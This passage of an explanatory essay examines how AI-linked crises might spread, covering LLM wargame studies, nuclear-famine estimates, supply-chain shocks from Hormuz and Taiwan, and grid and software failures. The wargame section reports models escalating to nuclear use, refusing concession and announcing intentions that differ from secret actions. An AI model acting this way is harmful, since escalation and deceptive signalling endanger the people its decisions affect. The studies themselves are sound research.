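Researchers have tried to measure some of these dangers by letting language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with models that are long obsolete. In each simulation, one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

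All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant move towards peace by the end. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7 percent of its actions.

Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers through 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

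At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Threats of strategic nuclear strikes, which destroy cities, came up in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. Across 268 nuclear moves, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of nuclear force, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. The opponent could not see that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all of them against the other models, but when there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of the time.

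Payne's rules explain part of the escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A real president who used a nuclear weapon to gain territory would also have to deal with the deaths and with the reactions of allies and voters. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much details such as language can matter. Models advised a nuclear-armed country in a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch won the game immediately with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. Adding an instruction to write its analysis in English raised the English rate to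 93 percent.

Jensen and colleagues took yet another approach. They put 76 crises written by experts to eight models and asked each to recommend one of five responses. All the models recommended nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers. GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, so its results can be compared directly:

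| Study | Task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | One move in a game where a launch wins without risk | 93–100% of runs |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

None of these numbers can serve as an estimate of how often the model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They mostly show that the answer depends on how someone sets up the question. Answers can also vary when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crises. A model this inconsistent is itself a danger if leaders treat a single answer as reliable.

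Only a comparison with people can show whether models are unusually aggressive. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared older models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed on what to do but differed significantly on particular actions. The models barely changed their behaviour when they simulated teams of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths", so they are poor substitutes for a real cabinet with strong personalities.

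These experiments provide little evidence about whether a war would spread to other countries. Payne's game has only two countries, and Jensen and colleagues deliberately left present-day alliances out of their crises. Rivera and colleagues included eight countries but measured how violent each one became, not whether others joined its wars. The experiments are relevant to whether a crisis turns nuclear, which matters because nuclear effects can cross borders even if no other country joins the war.

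### From burning cities to famine abroad

Suppose a nuclear war stays between two countries. Its bombs set cities on fire, which produces soot. If the heat carries the soot into the stratosphere, it is above the rain that would otherwise wash it out within weeks. Winds then spread it around the world, where it blocks sunlight for years. The growing season gets colder and shorter, harvests shrink, and countries that depend on imported food go hungry, especially if exporters keep their grain at home.

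Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues followed this chain to its end in a 2022 article in *Nature Food*. They combined models of climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people would starve by the end of the second year. These are three of their six scenarios:

| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | Deaths from hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
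| India–Pakistan, largest | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

India and Pakistan together have about 1.7 billion people. Even if all of them were among the 2.5 billion in the second row, 800 million people would starve in countries that took no part in the war.

That scenario goes well beyond what the two countries could do today. They had around 350 warheads between them in 2025, and neither has tested a weapon as powerful as 100 kilotons. The estimates also assume that all international food trade stops. If exporters kept selling, fewer people would starve, at least after a smaller war.

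The sharpest dispute is about how much soot would rise high into the atmosphere. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the war with 100 small weapons, including how the fires would behave. Only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 kilometres, some 25 times less than in the first row of the table, and they concluded that serious global cooling was very unlikely. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated fires burned in an American suburb, with much less fuel than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation ended too early. A later study led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depends heavily on how much fuel there is to burn.

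Real fires have tested parts of the chain. In 1991 Iraqi troops set more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells alight, and some scientists feared the smoke would damage harvests across Asia. The smoke stayed low, and its effects on the weather were mostly limited to the Gulf region. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in western Canada reached 12 kilometres. Sunlight then heated the soot, which lifted the smoke to 23 kilometres within two months. Satellites could still detect it eight months after the fires. So sunlight can lift soot further once it gets high enough, but a large fire doesn't always send it that high.

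In 2025 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published an assessment, requested by Congress, of the same chain from weapons to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. It found large uncertainties at many of the steps, including how much fuel cities contain and how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

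The dispute matters most for a small nuclear war. With 100 weapons of 15 kilotons, the famine abroad could be anything from very slight to worse than the war, and present evidence isn't enough to tell which. The dispute matters less for a war between the United States and Russia. Even a tenth of the soot assumed to reach the stratosphere would be 15 million tonnes, and Xia and colleagues estimate that 16 million tonnes would starve more than 900 million people. A nuclear war on that scale would very probably be a global catastrophe even if no third country joined the fighting.

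### What would keep such a war regional

The most important barrier to a war's effects spreading beyond its region is that nobody uses nuclear weapons. A conventional war can burn cities too, but it rarely burns many of them within days, and the Kuwaiti oil fires of 1991 suggest that most of its smoke would stay low. Nuclear powers have fought each other without using nuclear weapons, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

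For a war to stay in its region, outside powers must also stay out or limit their help. NATO governments have sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons but no combat troops, and the fighting has stayed mostly in Ukraine and Russia. Such restraint isn't guaranteed, and North Korea sent soldiers to fight for Russia in 2024. AI could make it harder to distinguish helping from joining. For example, if a foreign company's model chose the targets, the country under attack might treat the company's government as an enemy.

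Reliable communication between rivals helps when something goes wrong. Reiter credits American mediation with dampening escalation in South Asia in 1999 and 2002. In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days, until senior military officers agreed by telephone to stop. India disputed the United States' claim to credit for the ceasefire. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2's side could also have used a telephone call to explain that its last step was an accident. But an explanation helps only if the caller can still stop the attack, so commanders need a dependable way to recall autonomous weapons.

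## How far do shocks to trade and supply chains travel?

A war can stop factories and farms on another continent if they need parts, fuel or raw materials that mostly come from the war zone. These knock-on losses can reach countries that no soldier, missile or infection reaches.

### How a missing input stops production

A shortage of a cheap input can cause a large loss. A modern car contains dozens of microcontrollers, small chips that run parts such as the brakes and the engine and often cost only a few dollars. If one type runs out, the carmaker can't finish the car and loses a $30,000 sale. The size of the loss depends mostly on how hard the input is to replace. *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier in the United States, its customers' sales growth fell by 2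 to 3 percentage points, and the effect was strongest when the supplier made specialised goods.

Stocks and the time needed to switch suppliers determine how long production stops. Suppose a supplier is out of action for D days, its customer needs W days to bring in another one, and the customer has enough stock for S days. Production stops for about

min(D, W) − S

days, or not at all if the result is negative. With an outage of 90 days, a switching time of 60 and a stock of 20, the customer loses 40 days. A stock of 60 days would prevent the loss entirely. But the formula assumes that another supplier has something to spare. If hundreds of customers lose the same large supplier at once, there may not be enough left for all of them, and the price rises until some of them give up.

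When a shortage raises prices, the poorest buyers usually go without. Suppose rich and poor countries each use 50 million tonnes of a fertilizer a year, and a war removes 10 million tonnes from the market. For every 10 percent rise in price, rich countries use 1 percent less and poor countries 3 percent less. If both pay the same price, it has to rise by about 50 percent to reduce use by 10 million tonnes. Rich countries then use 5 percent less, or 2.5 million tonnes, and poor countries use 15 percent less, or 7.5 million tonnes.

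### Japan in 2011

The best measurements of how shocks spread through supply chains come from the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011. The disaster did not involve AI, but it was sudden and hit a limited area, and there are detailed records of which firms traded with each other.

*Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2021) uses a credit agency's records of firms' suppliers and customers to study how Japan's 2011 earthquake affected firms outside the disaster area. In the following year, sales growth was 3 to 4 percentage points lower for direct customers of firms in the disaster area, and about 3 points lower for their direct suppliers, than for firms with more distant links. Customers of customers and suppliers of suppliers also lost sales, though less. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only about 5 percent of Japan's output, but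 Carvalho and colleagues estimated, using a model of the whole economy, that the disaster reduced Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year.

*Firm-level propagation of shocks through supply-chain networks* (Inoue and Todo, 2019) simulated the disaster day by day across nearly a million Japanese firms. Each firm holds stocks of its inputs, reorders as they run down, and cuts production when any essential input runs short. The indirect losses came to roughly 2 percent of Japan's GDP, far more than the production lost at the firms hit directly. That total is several times the estimate of Carvalho and colleagues. One likely reason is that the simulated firms can buy only from their existing suppliers, whereas real firms would look for new ones.

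The losses also reached the United States. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* that output at Japanese-owned factories there fell almost in proportion to their imports from Japan, which means they had hardly any substitutes in the first months. Microcontrollers for cars were among the parts that ran short. The Japanese firm Renesas made about 40 percent of the world's supply, and its main factory was shut for nearly three months. Still, most production abroad recovered within the year, and nearly all the deaths were in Japan.

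### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A war can block a supply for much longer than three months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports. About 120 commercial ships a day used the strait before the war. MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026) counts 25 ships on 18 June, the most in two months, a day after the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement. The agreement soon began to break down. Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* (2026) reports that tanker traffic was still 90 percent below normal six months into the war.

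AI had some part in the fighting. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said his forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data, while humans made the final decisions about what to strike. There is no public evidence that AI started the war or led Iran to close the strait. But a blocked strait delays gas tankers in much the same way whether or not AI caused the war, so this war is evidence of how far losses could travel from any regional war near a chokepoint, including one that AI had caused.

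*Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (Global Issues, 2026) reports a comparison of trade in April 2026 with April 2025 by the International Trade Centre, an agency of the United Nations and the World Trade Organization. The comparison covered 12 energy, fertilizer and industrial products from seven countries that depend on the strait. The combined export volume of these products fell by 54 percent. Exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 95 percent, urea (the most widely used fertilizer) by 83 percent, and ammonia by 75 percent.

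The effects varied widely among importers. Japan had bought 91 percent of its crude oil from these seven countries, and its total crude imports fell by 64 percent. Thailand's crude imports rose by 62 percent because its refiners hurried to buy from other suppliers. Exporters elsewhere increased shipments of 10 of the 12 products, but they fully replaced the missing supplies of only two, ammonia and a common plastic. These figures cover a single month early in the war, when some countries could still draw on their stocks.

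The rest of the world absorbed much of the loss of oil from the Gulf. Before the war, around a quarter of seaborne oil passed through the strait. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecasts that world oil supply will fall by 5.2 percent in 2026 and consumption by 2.5 percent. Supply falls by much less than the strait's share partly because the war effectively began in March, some oil left by pipeline, and producers outside the Gulf sold more. Stocks cover most of the gap between supply and consumption. The average price of a barrel is still forecast to rise from $69 in 2025 to $91 in 2026, and every importer pays the higher price, including those that never bought oil from the Gulf.

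### From gas to fertilizer

Natural gas is the main raw material for ammonia, which is the main raw material for urea. The closure therefore reduced the supply of fertilizer both because plants in the Gulf couldn't ship what they made and because some plants elsewhere couldn't get gas. In May, the World Bank's *Fertilizer prices surge as Strait of Hormuz disruptions tighten supplies* reported that India had cut its production of urea and ammonia because it had too little liquefied gas. Asian and European prices for this gas had more than doubled by September. American gas prices mostly stayed below their February level, according to the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026). The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals can ship only so much of it, so foreign buyers can't compete for the rest.

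Oil and gas companies remove sulfur from their fuel and sell it to fertilizer makers, who turn it into sulfuric acid to dissolve phosphate rock. Before the war, nearly half of the sulfur traded by sea and about a third of all traded urea went through the Strait of Hormuz (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). By May the price of sulfur had doubled since January. OCP, the Moroccan phosphate company, brought forward maintenance at its plants, probably because of shortages of sulfur and ammonia, according to the World Bank. Morocco is more than 5,000 kilometres from the strait and has enormous reserves of phosphate rock, but it needs sulfur to turn the rock into fertilizer.

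Urea prices rose 80 percent between February and April, to more than $850 a tonne, but overall fertilizer prices rose less than in 2021 and 2022. The World Bank gives three reasons: many farmers in the Northern Hemisphere had already bought the season's supply, gas prices rose less than after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and some Gulf exporters began sending fertilizer overland to ports outside the strait.

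The World Bank's fertilizer index then fell by 22 percent in the third quarter and kept falling in October, which wiped out the rise that followed the closure. In the spring, the bank had expected the index to average more than 30 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. By October, it had lowered that forecast to 14 percent and expected the index to return to its 2025 level in 2027. In September, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026), from the International Food Policy Research Institute, found nitrogen prices returning to their pre-war levels. Phosphate, however, was still scarce and expensive because of the lack of sulfur.

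Lower prices don't show that the fertilizer got through. *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) reported at the end of October that the region's exports were still down by 70 percent. Other producers probably filled part of the gap. But prices can also fall because farmers have stopped buying, either because the planting season is over or because they can't afford fertilizer. The price index therefore doesn't show whether farmers found other suppliers or planted without fertilizer.

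Governments far from the Gulf also influenced how far the shock travelled. Arita, Wang and Glauber, in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, modelled what happens when other exporters restrict sales or importers subsidise their farmers. An export restriction keeps fertilizer cheap at home but, like a ban on grain exports, raises the price for everyone else. China tightened its restrictions on fertilizer exports during the crisis. A subsidy lets farmers keep buying at a high price, and their demand pushes the price up further. Each policy makes sense for the country that adopts it, but together they move the shortage to countries that can adopt neither.

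### Harvests and hunger

A fertilizer shortage takes months to become a food shortage. Dealers keep less fertilizer in stock than oil companies keep oil, and farmers need it within a few weeks of planting, according to *How the Strait of Hormuz Crisis Is Threatening Global Food Security* (2026) from the International Fertilizer Development Center (IFDC), which helps small farmers get fertilizer. Later deliveries can't save the crop. Farmers who can't get enough fertilizer plant a smaller area, use less per hectare or choose crops that need less. The harvest is then smaller, and by that time it is too late to make up the loss.

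The 2026 harvest held up well. On 4 December the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) put world cereal production at 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7 percent less than in 2025 but still slightly more than the 2,974 million tonnes it expects the world to use in 2026/27. Food prices in November were 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier. The war is only one cause. The World Bank also points to attacks on grain shipments in the Black Sea and to a very strong El Niño, the warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall in many farming regions.

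But this harvest is a weak test of the fertilizer shock, since many northern farmers had their supplies before the strait closed. The 2027 harvest will be a better test, and the early signs are mixed. FAO reports that high fertilizer and fuel costs are discouraging wheat farmers from planting more in most of the big producing countries outside South Asia. South Africa may plant about 10 percent less maize, partly because of El Niño, but Argentina and Brazil seem likely to have large maize crops. The World Bank thinks food prices in 2027 could be 12 percent above its main forecast if the conflicts worsen and El Niño does more damage than expected.

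Even a good world harvest can leave many people hungry. *The Iran war's impacts on global fertilizer markets and food production* (Hebebrand, Glauber and colleagues, 2026) found that the most vulnerable countries are those that rely heavily on Gulf fertilizer and gas, especially in Africa and South Asia. Shipping costs add to the problem. According to *Strait of Hormuz Closure* (Beer, 2026), some shipping companies have charged war-risk fees of up to $4,000 a container, and some have raised certain rates to East African ports by as much as 80 percent.

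The agency UN Trade and Development counts 61 vulnerable economies that depend on imports of both oil and cereals. Global Issues' *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that when food prices rise 5 percent faster than other prices, the risk of becoming dangerously thin rises by 15 percent for poor children and by 26 percent for children in landless rural families. These increases can't simply be scaled up to match the rise in world prices, because local prices depend on taxes, transport and exchange rates, and many poor families eat grain grown nearby.

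The largest figure for hunger comes from Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN task force on fertilizer shipments. He warned in November that if farmers keep missing planting seasons, 45 million people may face acute food insecurity, meaning that they can't get enough to eat and their lives or livelihoods are in immediate danger. He also said that Nepali farmers can no longer afford fertilizer and that food prices in Sudan doubled in six months (AFP, *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Sudan has been in a civil war since 2023, so disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz can explain only part of that rise. Moreira da Silva was also arguing for his own plan, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

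The plan would let just five fertilizer ships a day through the strait, and the UN says it could start within ten days of an agreement between Iran and the United States. Russia and Ukraine set a precedent from July 2022 to July 2023, when they kept fighting but let ships carry almost 33 million tonnes of Ukrainian grain and other food across the Black Sea. Moreira da Silva's task force has existed since March 2026, but by mid-November neither Iran nor the United States had agreed to its plan. So the main obstacle to getting fertilizer to Nepal is political, and more ships or bigger warehouses would not remove it.

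### Advanced chips from Taiwan

AI also has a chokepoint, because one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all the most powerful AI processors, most of them in Taiwan. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, 2024) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 69 percent in 2022. South Korea had most of the rest.

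A blockade of Taiwan would stop energy imports as well as chip exports. Taiwan imports over 95 percent of its energy, and its stocks of liquefied natural gas last less than two weeks. Before the Iran war, about a third of that gas came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, so Taiwan's chip supply depends partly on a second chokepoint.

The table gives estimates of how much each economy's annual output would fall in the first year of a war over Taiwan or a blockade of it. Bloomberg Economics, in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024), modelled a war that drew in the United States and a blockade without a war. The Institute for Economics and Peace modelled a blockade for its *Global Peace Index 2023*.

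| Estimate | World | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, war | 10.2% | 40% | 16.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, blockade | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace, blockade | 2.8% | Almost 40% | 7% |

The percentage losses are smaller outside Taiwan and China, but the rest of the world's economy is so much larger that they add up to a large share of the total. Weighting the percentages by the size of each economy at the time puts Taiwan and China's combined share of the world's loss at about a third in both of Bloomberg's cases and a little over half in the institute's estimate. Whether most of the damage would stay with the two of them therefore depends on which model is right, and no past event is similar enough to test either. Both estimates predate most of the boom in spending on AI data centres, which has made other economies more dependent on Taiwanese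 chips.

New factories have reduced this dependence a little. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024, and in October 2025 it finished the first wafer (a silicon disc that holds many chips) there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors. Those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, though TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona too. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group expected Taiwan's share of the most advanced chipmaking capacity to fall to 47 percent by 2032 and the United States' share to reach 28 percent. Even then, a war over Taiwan could suddenly remove almost half of the world's supply of these chips, and a new factory takes several years to build.

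People who run out of grain starve within weeks, but a data centre that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones for years. The worst immediate shortages might be in products that need a steady supply of new chips, such as cars, phones and medical equipment. Losing a tenth of the world's output would still kill people in poor countries, mainly through lost jobs, smaller public budgets and less aid. None of these estimates count those deaths.

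### How distance dilutes a loss

In Japan in 2011 and the Gulf in 2026, the fighting or destruction covered a small part of the world, but the economic losses reached much further. The losses generally shrank as they spread. Like the banks with spare money that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, each affected firm or country absorbs part of the loss by using up stock, finding another supplier or making do with a little less.

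Dilution protects people less when they have no money to spare. If food prices rise 10 percent, a household that spends a tenth of its income on food loses 1 percent of its income, which is an annoyance. A household that spends 60 percent on food loses 6 percent and may have to cut meals.

It is also weaker for the second of two shocks. The World Bank warns that the world has already run down its oil stocks and is more exposed to the next shock. Its researchers also found that price swings in one commodity explain more of the swings in others during a crisis. If a war over Taiwan began while the Strait of Hormuz was still closed, importers would have smaller stocks, higher debts and fewer alternative suppliers than in February 2026.

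Whether the Iran war counts as contained depends on deaths that may not happen until 2027. If 45 million people go hungry, as the UN estimates could happen, and 1 in 1,000 of them die as a result (a rate chosen only for illustration), hunger would kill 45,000 people, nearly all of them far from the Gulf. That could be more than the number killed in the fighting, in which case most of the war's deaths would be in countries that took no part in it.

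## Would a collapse of power, cloud or software systems stay in one region?

A failure in a power grid or a widely used program can cross a border within seconds, whereas a fertilizer shortage takes months to shrink a harvest. How far the failure spreads depends on what connects the places it affects. A power failure spreads through wires, so it stops at the edge of the grid. Software fails wherever it is installed, so an airline in Atlanta and a hospital in Sydney can go down in the same minute even though nothing passes between them.

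The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the big software failures of 2017 to 2025 are the best evidence of how far an AI-caused failure of the same systems might spread and how long it might last, although AI caused none of them.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Protective devices disconnect its power stations and lines before they burn out. In a typical cascade, one line disconnects and its load moves to other lines, which then overload and disconnect too. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power this way in August 2003.

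The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with voltage that was too high. Lightly loaded power lines push the voltage up, and power stations can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in the lines without doing useful work. A station that disconnects stops absorbing it, so the voltage rises at neighbouring stations, and their protection systems may disconnect them too.

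ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's grid operators, traces the blackout second by second. At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second later. Supply then fell short of demand, and automatic systems in Spain and Portugal began cutting off customers. Cutting off customers can save a grid that is short of power, but it doesn't lower a high voltage and may raise it further.

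At 12:33:21 the Iberian generators had fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's, and protective devices disconnected the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The Iberian system collapsed completely three seconds later, according to the early chronology from ENTSO-E (2025). The whole cascade took 27 seconds. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, who coordinated the investigation, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. Operators therefore had 21 seconds from the start of the cascade to understand a kind of blackout that Europe had never seen.

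Operators also had poor tools for controlling voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, close to the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal allowed 420. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage. Operators had to manually switch on the equipment that absorbs reactive power, and about 42 percent of its capacity was not connected when the cascade began.

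The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal briefly disrupted a small area of south-west France but caused no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). If the power lines between Spain and France had stayed connected, generators running out of step could have sent damaging surges into France. Disconnecting the lines worked partly because it was automatic and partly because few lines cross the Pyrenees.

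The same lines then helped to restart the Spanish grid. Most power stations need outside electricity before they can produce any. At 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, operators brought the first line from France back into service, and Morocco's connection followed at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power also began to rebuild the grid. Portugal's two plants of this kind failed to start at first and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. By 07:00 the next morning, Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95 percent of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

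The direct harm fell almost entirely inside Spain and Portugal. Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They detected no increase in Portugal. Over the full week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Spain's main business lobby estimated the loss at €1.6 billion and warned that refineries might need a week or more to recover. CaixaBank Research estimated the net effect on the quarter's output at less than €400 million.

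The blackout also disrupted telecommunications much further away. Several remote communities in Greenland lost telephone, internet and television because they rely on a satellite station in the Canary Islands. heise online's *Blackout in Spain actually cut satellite connections in Greenland* explains that the station kept running, but its data cables pass through mainland Spain. Service returned overnight, according to Reuters' *Greenland satellite services restored after Spanish blackout* (2025). Morocco kept its electricity, but the Internet Society describes a collapse in traffic there on the network of Orange, a large telephone company. The protective devices at the border could stop the electrical cascade but not these telecommunications failures.

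They also can't stop a failure that starts on both sides of the border. Solar inverters, which convert the output of panels for the grid, often receive software updates over the internet. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Sungrow, shipped more than half of the world's inverters in 2024. If a faulty or malicious update switched off inverters in Spain, India and Brazil at the same time, each country would need enough spare generation of its own to replace the lost power.

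### Failures that follow the customer list

Three large software failures reached many countries by different routes.

| Failure | Shared component | Reach | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Ukrainian accounting software, then Windows networks | About 65 countries | Days to weeks | Over $10 billion worldwide |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security program for Windows | About 8.5 million machines worldwide | Hours to about ten days | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
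| Amazon, October 2025 | A database service in Virginia | Nearly 70,000 organisations | About 15 hours | $500–650 million for US companies |

NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread to other countries. Military hackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, a program that many firms in Ukraine use to file taxes. The code copied itself through each firm's internal network, using a flaw in Windows and stolen passwords, and made the data on each computer unreadable. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had installed M.E.Doc on a single computer in Odesa, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg, but had to rebuild about 45,000 computers around the world. Ukraine had most of the infected machines, but most of the known financial losses fell on multinational companies such as Maersk, Merck and FedEx, whose offices in Ukraine were on the same network as their offices elsewhere.

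The attack mostly stopped spreading within a day because the code searched for new targets mainly inside local networks. Repairs took longer, and Maersk needed about ten days even with some luck. The attack had wiped every copy of the data that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the code could reach it.

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash every time they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer couldn't download the correction, so in many cases a technician had to go to the machine and delete a file. About 97 percent of the affected machines were running again six days after the failure. China largely escaped because few Chinese companies buy CrowdStrike's products, but nothing at its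 border would have blocked the update.

Amazon's failure began in Northern Virginia, in the most popular group of data centres run by AWS, its cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies. Two automated systems there tried to update the same data at once, and a hidden defect left other programs unable to find the address of DynamoDB, a database service, according to Actuarial Review. Several other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB also failed (InfoQ, 2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the disruption from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. The disruption stopped the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. Engineers corrected the address by hand and then worked through the backlog.

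CrowdStrike's update was a common-cause failure, NotPetya spread by contagion inside companies, and the Amazon outage was mostly a knock-on loss from a chokepoint. The difference affected the cost because once Amazon had repaired its system in Virginia, its customers' services could recover without anyone visiting their offices. CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for little more than an hour, but people had to repair the machines one by one. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) gives the Amazon outage's cost to American companies as $500 million to $650 million. Parametrix, the monitoring company which made that estimate, had put the CrowdStrike loss about ten times higher.

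The Amazon outage affected more than 2,000 large organisations, but analysts at CyberCube considered it well within what insurers expect, according to Carrier Management (2025). Nine days later, a mistaken configuration change caused widespread problems in Microsoft's cloud. A company that used one provider and kept its backup with the other could have kept working through either outage, but would have lost both systems if the outages had happened on the same day.

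### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in the programming language for about a decade. An attacker could use them to take control of a server without a password. Because an estimated 70 percent of websites run on PHP, either flaw could have become a common-cause failure on a far larger scale than CrowdStrike's. Researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.

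*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The lead was short. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that mass attacks began soon after its release. A published fix can help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

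On 21 October, website operators around the world took services offline to protect them. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that this downtime doesn't show that anyone had hacked those sites. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that day that it had seen no attacks, but five days later it confirmed attacks and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to repair their systems. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fix.

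The speed of discovery matters because flaws pile up. If people find F serious flaws a month in the software an organisation uses, and it takes M months to fix each one, then on average it has

F × M

known flaws open at any time. With one flaw every two months and a month to fix it, the average is 0.5. If AI raises discovery to five a month, the average rises to 5, and the organisation would have to fix each flaw in about three days to get back to 0.5. An attacker who holds several open flaws can use a second one when defenders close the first, and self-copying AI could exploit them without waiting for a human attacker.

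Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told *Fortune* that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. Yang thinks this imbalance may be temporary, since AI could also install fixes automatically. Old flaws are also finite, so a thorough search may eventually make widely used software safer.

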